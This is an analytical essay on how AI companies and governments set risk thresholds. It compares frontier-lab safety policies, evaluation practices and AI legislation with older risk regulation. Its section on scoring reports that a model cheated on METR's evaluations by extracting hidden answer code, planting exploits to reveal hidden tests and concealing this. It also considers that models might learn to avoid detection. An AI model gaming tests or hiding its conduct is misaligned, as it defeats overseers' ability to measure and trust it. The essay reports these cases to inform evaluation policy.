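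Nobody can rule out a capability with certainty, so "cannot rule out" is incomplete without a probability. It could mean a 40% chance that a model is Critical or a 1% chance, and OpenAI's statement didn't include a figure. If wrongly treating a model as safe is 39 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, as it was for the imaginary panel, the company should take precautions whenever the chance is above 2.5%. A company that thought the first error was only four times as bad would wait until the chance reached 20%. If the company published its cut-off and its estimate of the chance, outsiders could see whether they disagree with its level of caution or with its interpretation of the test results.

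In February 2026, Anthropic faced similar uncertainty but gave a firmer verdict, determining that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This reduced the harm a mistaken verdict could do. But a reader who saw only the verdict would have thought the evidence much clearer than Anthropic did.

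### Scoring a model that cheats

Testers who agree on the burden of proof may still disagree on what counts as a test result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

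METR got three very different answers, depending on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | What the scoring assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | The attempt shows nothing either way |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | The model could have done the task honestly |

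The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a hypothetical company rule required stronger safeguards above 16 hours, the model would be exempt only if testers counted cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method. Using the figure from that method, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

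Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, since a copied answer is useless on a real job. It is less suitable for someone worried about attacks, because real attackers don't have to follow rules, and a model that breaks into the test has shown some hacking skill. The same attempt could reasonably count as a failure when assessing software engineering and as a warning sign when assessing cybersecurity.

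Much of the disagreement is factual. Testers could reword the instructions and rerun the tasks to investigate whether the model could have done them honestly, and METR believes that prompts and wording affect how often models cheat. How to score the cases that remain unclear is a value choice, because counting them as failures makes a missed danger more likely, while counting them as successes makes a false alarm more likely.

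METR published all three figures but treated none of them as a robust measurement. The 95% interval was 5 to 40 hours for the lowest figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so any estimate above 16 hours depends on very few results.

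Instead, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but readers can't check the unpublished scores. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

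METR interpreted the model's misbehaviour in a way that others might dispute. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A more trusting assessor would see the same decline as good news. Either view could be correct, so before the next model arrives, testers should say what evidence would lower their concern.

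### Marginal risk and Anthropic's competitors

The baseline in the laboratory trial was internet access with all AI tools blocked. A company can instead use existing models as its baseline. The choice matters most when the company is deciding whether to release a model similar to one already on the market.

The case for using marginal risk follows from the expected-loss rule. Suppose two companies each have a model that would create a 3% yearly risk of the same attack, and an attacker needs only one of them. As long as one model is available, withholding the other does not reduce the risk. In the cut-off formula, e is zero, so no level of risk would justify the cost of restricting the other model.

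But if both companies reason this way, each correctly reports a marginal risk close to zero, both release their models, and the public faces a 3% risk that neither takes responsibility for. A regulator who could restrict both models would prevent that entire risk. Marginal risk may therefore be the right measure for one company's decision but not for a government's.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the risk starts at 0.5% a year and each company releases any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models. After 20 such releases the total could reach 2.5%, the imaginary panel's cut-off, although every release met the standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate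 base cases. That advice helps only if someone also decides which base case is appropriate and whether companies may update it as new models are released.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking equivalent precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general commitment with narrower ones that depend on other companies.

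These conditions remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
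| There is strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race with a competitor that has weak safeguards, which could be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. It has to delay only if the evidence about competitors is "clear" or "strong", so it is free to proceed when nobody knows what a rival is doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell.

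Anthropic's reason is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

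The first argument depends on factual claims that outsiders can't easily test, including how far a pause would set Anthropic back and whether its presence at the frontier makes rivals more careful. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe these claims. But this kind of collective action problem is possible, and the two-company example shows that it can arise even when everyone is honest.

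Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it was binding itself to pause. A commenter on the post replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Williams and Freund were initially negative about the change, particularly the loss of the pause commitment. They think this loss makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying the policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest statement of its limits.

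This is one of the most openly justified choices described here. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports that estimate the absolute risk remaining after safeguards, and must separately explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to encourage regulation.

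Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" conceals a judgment, because those risks are unavoidable for Anthropic but not for a government that could regulate every developer. For its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy suggests a better approach, which is to compare the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because the date is fixed, this baseline can't rise with each release. Companies could publish two figures for every harm, one relative to a fixed year and one relative to the models already available.

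### How severe a harm has to be

A company's framework covers only harms above some level of severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The second version, published in April 2025, kept the economic threshold but changed the other to the death or grave injury of "thousands of people". An attack that killed 500 people could have counted under the first definition but doesn't count under the second unless it also gravely injured many others or caused economic damage on that scale.

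OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it means a harm just below the bar doesn't trigger the framework's safeguards, however likely it is. The definition doesn't specify whether the deaths must come from one event, so an assessor could include or exclude a model that contributes to many small attacks.

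OpenAI's cut-off also compares lives with money. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, someone who considered these two losses equally bad would value each death or grave injury at $100 million, about seven times the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. OpenAI may not have meant to treat them as equivalent, and it could clarify this.

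Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it means the term in its plain sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. By not setting a numerical threshold, Anthropic avoids an arbitrary line at 1,000 or 10,000 deaths, but two assessors who agreed that an attack would kill 50,000 people could disagree about whether the policy applies.

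OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal document, counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" as systemic risks, so someone has to judge how large a risk must be to be material.

### Harms and attackers left outside

A framework can exclude some harms because of their type. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework gives special attention to a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion was that it didn't fit these five criteria.

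The criteria make the decision easier to follow than a bare list of risks would. But whether a harm is "measurable" depends on the state of testing, not on how severe the harm is. Requiring measurability keeps out thresholds that nobody could apply, but it also excludes severe dangers that testers don't yet know how to measure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He also reported an evaluation by OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. He accepted that society has to provide part of the response, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI could help readers judge the exclusions by publishing how it assessed each excluded harm against each criterion.

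Raman and colleagues draw the boundary much more widely, counting discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption as potentially intolerable risks alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They argue that concentrating on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities can distract from harms that existing models already cause. A company could answer that a framework covering every harm would no longer set priorities, and that the company handles ordinary harms elsewhere. The disagreement is partly about whether widespread unfairness can be as intolerable as mass death, and capability tests can't settle that question.

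Anthropic gave less explanation for some of its own exclusions. Williams and Freund found that it stated no reason for removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks in its February 2026 rewrite, or for removing references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had never been a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would be a factual judgment, and a debatable one, since six months later OpenAI paused work because of a model's cyber capabilities. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic considered such harms improbable, not severe enough or better handled under other policies.

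Anthropic explained its exclusion of certain attackers more fully. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard it called ASL-3, so that protections against model theft no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in version 3.4, the danger from biological weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which works on every request, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't affect the risk much.

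A critic can challenge each part of that explanation, for instance by arguing that a thief could publish the stolen model for everyone to use. But the company did not say how much risk it was accepting. An estimate such as "a 1% yearly chance that an insider steals the model" would have let readers compare that risk with the cost of guarding against it.

### Safety buffers and revised thresholds

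Tests can underestimate a model, and a model can improve between tests. A safety buffer allows for this by triggering precautions before a model reaches the real danger point. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used a sixfold buffer measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and finds that a model is at least six times below the danger point, the model will still be at least 1.5 times below it at the next test.

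The size of a buffer depends on facts, such as how quickly capabilities grow and how far tests fall short of what a determined attacker could achieve. It also depends on how many false alarms the company will accept to avoid one missed danger. A twelvefold buffer would catch more dangerous models in time than a smaller one, but it would also delay more harmless models.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict capabilities that precisely. It judged the resulting risk minimal. Anthropic argued that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure, and its revised policy dropped the number and required informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities.

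The company deserves credit for admitting the shortfall, and a number that nobody can measure gives little protection. But greater uncertainty is usually a reason to widen the margin, not to leave its size unstated. Raman and colleagues recommend margins wide enough to cover uncertainty in the risk estimates and the safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the value judgment and changed only the units, for example by promising to add safeguards whenever its staff saw at least a 10% chance that a model would cross the threshold before the next test. These forecasts would be rough, but outsiders could check them against later results.

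Revising a threshold can move the margin in ways that are hard to follow. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Since May 2026 it has covered consequences comparable to or worse than those of Covid-19, so it now includes less severe attacks. The capability requirement also changed. A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" an attacker such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it has to replace expertise that such a team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

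The first change makes the threshold easier to cross, and the second probably makes it harder. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be true, and the new wording is more specific about what testers should look for, but readers can't tell whether the company now tolerates more risk or less. Anthropic could clarify this by describing several hypothetical models and stating which would cross the old threshold and which the new one.

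## Who is entitled to make the value choice

AI companies currently make most of the value judgments behind AI risk thresholds, largely because no public body has taken them on. Governments faced a similar problem when they began to regulate chemicals, food and greenhouse gases. In each field, they tried to give scientists the factual questions and let someone with public authority decide how much risk to tolerate, but the scientists still made some of the value judgments.

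### Chemicals, food and the climate

Around 1980, critics suspected American health agencies of adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to suit the policies they preferred, and some wanted a separate scientific body to make all the estimates. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the idea at Congress's request. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The council advised agencies to keep the two distinct and to publish an assessment before deciding whether to regulate. It advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation, since they need to know what officials are trying to decide.

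Outsiders could then check an estimate without having to separate it from a policy. But the council recognised that assessors have to choose an assumption wherever the evidence doesn't settle a question, such as whether benign tumours in rats count as a sign of cancer. It recommended written guidelines to make these choices consistent. Even so, a rule to assume the worse case when in doubt reflects a view about how cautious to be.

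The council's later report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), dealt with a different failure. Assessors who work apart from the public can accurately answer a question that none of the people affected were asking. A careful estimate of cancer deaths near an incinerator is of little use to residents whose main worry is asthma. The report recommended that scientists, officials and affected people decide together what to assess, and keep talking during the analysis. This makes the estimates more relevant, but it takes longer and gives interested parties more chances to influence the numbers.

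The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets food standards, adopted principles in 2003 to address these assumptions directly. Under the principles, officials consult the experts and other interested parties, then write a "risk assessment policy" before the experts begin their assessment. The policy might, for instance, tell toxicologists to base their estimates on people who eat unusually large amounts of a food. Officials therefore choose how cautious the estimates should be, and the experts apply that choice.

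Officials can't foresee every choice, and some expert conventions are older than the rule. To find the "acceptable daily intake" of an additive, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that didn't harm animals and divide it by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. Some evidence supports both factors, but no experiment established that 100 was the right amount of caution. The experts themselves call the resulting intake acceptable.

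Officials still have to decide what to do with a finished assessment. In 2012 the Codex commission voted on limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. Its expert advisers had already judged small residues safe, but the limits passed by only 69 votes to 67. Some opponents disputed the science, while others objected to the drug for reasons that the safety assessment didn't cover.

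Climate scientists went furthest in declining to make the value judgment. In a 1992 treaty, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't define "dangerous". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrote in its 2001 report that science can inform the decision about what is dangerous, but that the decision itself is a value judgment for social and political processes. Governments eventually made that decision, agreeing in 2010 to limit warming to 2°C and in 2015 to keep it well below 2°C while trying for 1.5°C.

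The IPCC's position protected its authors from the charge that they were making policy, but it didn't keep all value judgments out of their work. The 2001 report contained a chart, called the "burning embers", whose bars changed from white through yellow to red as warming made the risks more worrying, and the authors had to decide where the red began. The panel left an updated version out of its 2007 report, and the scientists who drew it published it in a journal two years later.

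Governments were also slow, taking 18 years to put a number on "dangerous". AI developers release new models every few months, and while governments deliberate, the companies' own risk tolerances apply.

### What AI laws and codes leave to developers

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic" risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count, though it might not under OpenAI's framework, which refers to thousands. Dividing the damage figure by the number of people, as was done earlier for OpenAI's framework, gives about $20 million for each death or serious injury, compared with $100 million for OpenAI's. Legislators and OpenAI probably didn't intend to set such an exchange rate, but elected officials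 chose California's figures in public, and voters can object to them.

The law applies to "foreseeable and material" risks without fixing a probability, and leaves large developers to describe in a published framework how they identify and reduce those risks. A company that tolerates a 1% yearly chance of such an incident and one that tolerates 0.001% could both comply, as long as each publishes its framework and follows it.

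New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general and courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Later amendments, agreed with the governor, replaced much of the act with provisions modelled on California's and removed the ban, leaving developers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

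The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues point out that it recommends that companies define their own tolerances but offers little guidance on how. This is understandable, since no single limit would suit everything the framework covers, from shopping recommendations to medical devices. But it means that a company can follow the framework fully while setting any tolerance it likes.

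For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves open who makes that judgment. In practice, the system's provider judges first because it runs the risk management process.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out manipulation, although OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025. But under the code, developers define their own criteria for accepting these risks. The criteria must include measurable tiers and a safety margin, and a developer shouldn't proceed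 if it finds the risk unacceptable by those criteria.

The European Commission can challenge that standard. Under the Act, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. A public body can therefore make the final decision in Europe, but only case by case and after the developer has chosen a tolerance. If the Commission never says what level of risk it would have accepted, later developers have to guess what tolerance it will allow.

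| Rule | Who decides which harms count | Who decides how much risk is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The legislature | The developer |
| NIST framework | The organisation using it | The same organisation |
| EU Code of Practice | The code, for four named risks | The developer, unless the Commission intervenes |

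Public bodies have fairly consistently specified which harms matter but left the acceptable probability to companies. This may be because a severity threshold is easier to defend than a probability threshold. A legislator who votes to cover incidents with more than 50 victims appears protective, while one who votes to tolerate a 0.1% yearly chance of such an incident appears to permit it.

### California's independent verifiers

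An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let private organisations make this choice. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. To get a licence, a body would have needed a plan that "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk". The attorney general would have considered factors such as the qualifications of the body's staff and the rigour of its evaluation methods, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A body could meet these criteria for competence and still set a lax standard.

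If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. A private body's tolerance for risk would then have weakened the legal claims of people who had never agreed to it. Developers could also have looked for the most lenient body, since the attorney general could license several.

Legislators dropped this arrangement. The governor approved the final law on 9 September 2026, and its text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It sets up "independent verification organizations" with a narrower role. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks, propose their own metrics and methods, and manage conflicts of interest. A developer can pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or name anyone to set one.

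The bill also doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing a draft from earlier in 2026, described the verifiers as "super-auditors" who could assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. Somebody still has to decide how far beyond the minimum is enough, and by default that will be the verifier or its client.

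A state agency must convene working groups on standards and criteria that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". Giving technical people the most certain role makes sense for deciding how to test a model. But if the working groups also start deciding what result is good enough, people with no technical role may not take part in that decision.

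Courts could end up making the value judgment instead. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, so a judge or jury can still decide that the developer took an unreasonable risk. Jurors have a better claim than auditors to speak for the public. But they decide after the harm has happened, and a company that caused thousands of deaths might be unable to pay the damages.

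Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote a companion law that requires AI auditors to register with the state. She says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". Independent auditors help because they can catch a company that underestimates its risk, but they don't stop the company from choosing how much risk is acceptable.

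Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and convened an expert group to recommend stronger laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Engineers can design a reliable switch, but a rule for when to use it would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, and California hasn't yet said who would decide that.

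### The mandates of the scientific panels

International bodies have mostly followed the IPCC in informing policy without prescribing it. The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. An OECD meeting summary (2025) describes the report's purpose as supporting policymakers with expert information and evidence. Neither the panel nor the report has a mandate to specify how much risk is acceptable.

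Experts at that OECD meeting, held in November 2024, wanted to keep the roles apart and discussed the need for separate reports on the science of advanced AI and on policy responses to it. Some also distinguished risk tolerance, which they considered normative, from the level of risk, which researchers can assess empirically. To handle disagreements within the group, one expert suggested publishing the spread of opinions rather than insisting on a consensus. A panel that did this would not have to decide which of its members' estimates the public should act on.

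The EU's scientific panel has a little more power. Its independent experts advise the Commission's AI Office on testing and classifying models, and can send it a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at the EU level. The Commission decides how to respond. But the experts must judge how strong a suspicion justifies an alert, which depends on how they weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. The Commission could make that choice for them in advance, as Codex officials are supposed to do, for example by asking for an alert whenever the panel sees at least a 5% chance that a model exceeds a stated level of risk.

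The bigger difference from climate policy is that the AI panels report to no body that has agreed to choose a limit. The IPCC reported to governments that had already signed a treaty and met every year to negotiate under it, so they could eventually choose 2°C. Until a body agrees to choose a limit for AI, a company is the most likely user of the panels' estimates, and it will compare them with its own tolerance for risk.

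### The claim of regulators

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", although they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. They don't defend the claim at length, but one argument for it is that a dangerous model puts people at risk who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. These people can't opt out of the risk, but they can at least vote a government out of office. Regulators can also consult the public before setting a limit, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its safety goals in 1983.

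A regulator could set a risk threshold without designing the safeguards. Each company would work out the matching capability thresholds, and companies could compete to find cheaper ways of staying under the limit. Koessler and colleagues see this as a way to avoid locking in measures that soon become outdated. The regulator would then have to check the companies' risk estimates, which takes a lot of expertise. Because companies gain from low estimates, it may have to produce its own.

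One difficulty is that a government answers only to its own citizens. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American regulator accepted a 1% yearly chance that a model would contribute to a pandemic, most of the people who might die would have had no say. Other countries could restrict the model within their borders, but that wouldn't protect them from a pandemic that began elsewhere. An international limit would address this problem, but agreeing on one would involve the kind of delay that climate negotiators experienced.

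Governments also have their own interests in AI. They want tax revenue, economic growth and military advantages from it, and some own or fund parts of the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different bodies, largely because critics didn't trust one agency to do both. A government that treats AI as a race may need a similar division before the public can trust the level of risk it accepts.

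Most regulators are appointed, and their expertise may be as technical as that of company staff. Their legitimacy comes from the legislature that gives them the job, and a vague instruction to prevent "unacceptable" risk gives them very little legitimacy. Legislators who don't want to choose an exact threshold could set bounds for it, such as a yearly chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% for an attack that kills 1,000 people, and require the regulator to justify its choice within them.

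### The charge against technologists

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic institutions. They say these technologists use talk of an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker safety standards, particularly for military AI. Governments made this possible by failing to agree on risk tolerances themselves.

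Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour, held that a technologist's role in a democratic society ends with quantifying the risk. He regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a mark of an autocratic society.

Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm, which he called individual and societal. In individual valuation, each further day of a person's disability counts as worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. Societal valuation considers only the total harm. According to Starr, democracies combine the two, while autocracies and military organisations lean towards the societal approach. He argued that an autocracy counts only an accident's expected direct harm, and the decision becomes "rather automatic".

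An assessor who applies the cut-off formula without first asking the deciding body whether some harms deserve extra weight has chosen the societal scale on that body's behalf.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their safety thresholds from elsewhere, which complicates Khlaaf and West's claim that broad democratic deliberation largely established the American ones. Starr, an engineer, recommended limiting the yearly risk of death from nuclear power to about one in 10,000 per person because people normally accept that much risk in everyday life. If everyone in a country of 300 million faced that risk, about 30,000 of them would die each year. An engineer who proposes such a limit goes well beyond quantifying risk, even if he leaves the final decision to others.

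Still, a company that sets a limit for its own product is in a different position from an engineer who recommends one to a public authority. The officials who copied limits from other industries answered to a government and had nothing to sell, whereas an AI company profits directly from choosing a lenient tolerance.

The claim that technologists push standards downwards fits some cases better than others. Anthropic does use competition to justify accepting more risk when it argues that a company which pauses alone may make the world less safe. But the scientists who proposed red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety wanted stricter limits than any government had adopted. The complaint about legitimacy would apply to them too if they imposed those limits rather than just proposing them, because people who lose a useful medicine to excessive caution also have a claim to be heard.

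### Disclosure instead of a verdict

Standards bodies are another candidate. Under the AI Act, European standards organisations write technical standards, including some on risk management, that companies can follow to show they comply. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considers how these organisations should handle what the paper calls hard normative questions, such as what fairness requires.

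Standards organisations could answer the ethical questions themselves, but their committees are technical and tend to exclude the public. They could instead record an existing consensus, as one major standards body had usually done. But a consensus can be wrong, and where there is none, the standard stays vague and the developer makes the choice. Laux and colleagues therefore recommend standards that require testing, documentation and public reporting. People with more legitimacy would then make the ethical decision, using information that the developer might otherwise have kept private.

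Disclosure works well when the people who receive it can refuse the product. A hospital that learns how often a diagnostic system misses cancers in older women can decide not to buy it. Disclosure works less well for an attack carried out with a released model, because the potential victims can't avoid the risk by refusing to use the model. In that case, disclosure has to reach someone who can restrict the model for everybody.

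A standard could usefully require each developer to publish its estimate of the yearly probability of a given harm, the percentile it used, the tolerance it compared the estimate with, and the name of whoever approved that tolerance. Legislators could then see if one company accepted ten times the risk of another and ask both to explain. Most companies don't publish anything so specific, and a standards committee could require it without deciding which company is right.

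### The case for letting experts decide

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave the whole decision to experts. OpenAI confirmed a critical cyber capability in its Astra model within a month of announcing that it couldn't rule one out. But SB 813 gives California's agency until January 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers, though the governor's order shortened some of the deadlines. A legislature that had to approve every release would either delay harmless models for months or approve models it didn't understand.

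A legislature could set tolerances for the main harms in advance and let experts apply them to each model within days. Similarly, the British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England's experts then decide on interest rates without asking ministers each time. For a harm that nobody had foreseen, the legislature could allow the experts to impose a temporary restriction that lapses after, say, 60 days unless the deciding body confirms it. By allowing this, the legislature itself would be choosing to accept some false alarms in exchange for time to think.

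Secrecy is a more serious problem. Some of the evidence about biological weapons is too dangerous to publish, companies want to protect trade secrets, and governments hold intelligence about possible attackers. A public debate about a particular model's abilities could help those attackers. But most of the sensitive information concerns the risk estimate rather than the limit. Announcing that a country will tolerate at most a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people would not help an attacker. A small group with security clearance could estimate the risk and report only whether it exceeds the public limit, although outsiders would then have to trust the group's estimate. A second cleared team, working independently, would make that easier.

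The argument from competence is that experts should make the value choice because ordinary people and politicians handle small probabilities badly. Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, in which a change of wording reversed the majority's choice, gives this some support. Experts are more used to thinking about one chance in 10,000, and they may notice that a proposed limit on biological risk is far stricter than the one for cyberattacks.

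Expertise offers only limited protection against the influence of wording. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Participants, including the doctors, chose surgery less often when its results were described as a chance of dying rather than a chance of surviving. Experts can help a deciding body to be consistent by showing it what its answers imply, without supplying the answers themselves.

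People who work on frontier AI have usually concluded that its benefits justify some risk, or they would have gone elsewhere, while many who study catastrophic risks entered the field because they were already worried. A panel drawn from either group could be excellent at estimating risk but unrepresentative in how much risk it would accept. The OECD reported that participants in its workshop on thresholds warned about groupthink and noted that different groups may prioritise different risks according to their expertise, influence or values.

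### Whom the surveyed experts would choose

The OECD survey asked experts directly who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 of them rated each of these five options, on the survey's scale from −2 to 2:

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
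| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last option had the lowest rating of all 98 statements in the survey, and it is close to what American law and the Seoul commitments provide for. The experts were neutral on average about governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them, which resembles the European arrangement. Their doubts about governments acting alone are in tension with the view that regulators have the best claim, though none of the options clearly covers a regulator who consults widely and then decides.

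The preference for panels is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the respondents advise the OECD, which itself brings governments, business and civil society together, so they may favor the format more than other people would. The survey also asked about thresholds as a whole, so its results don't distinguish respondents who want scientists for the estimates and citizens for the tolerance from those who want everyone involved in both.

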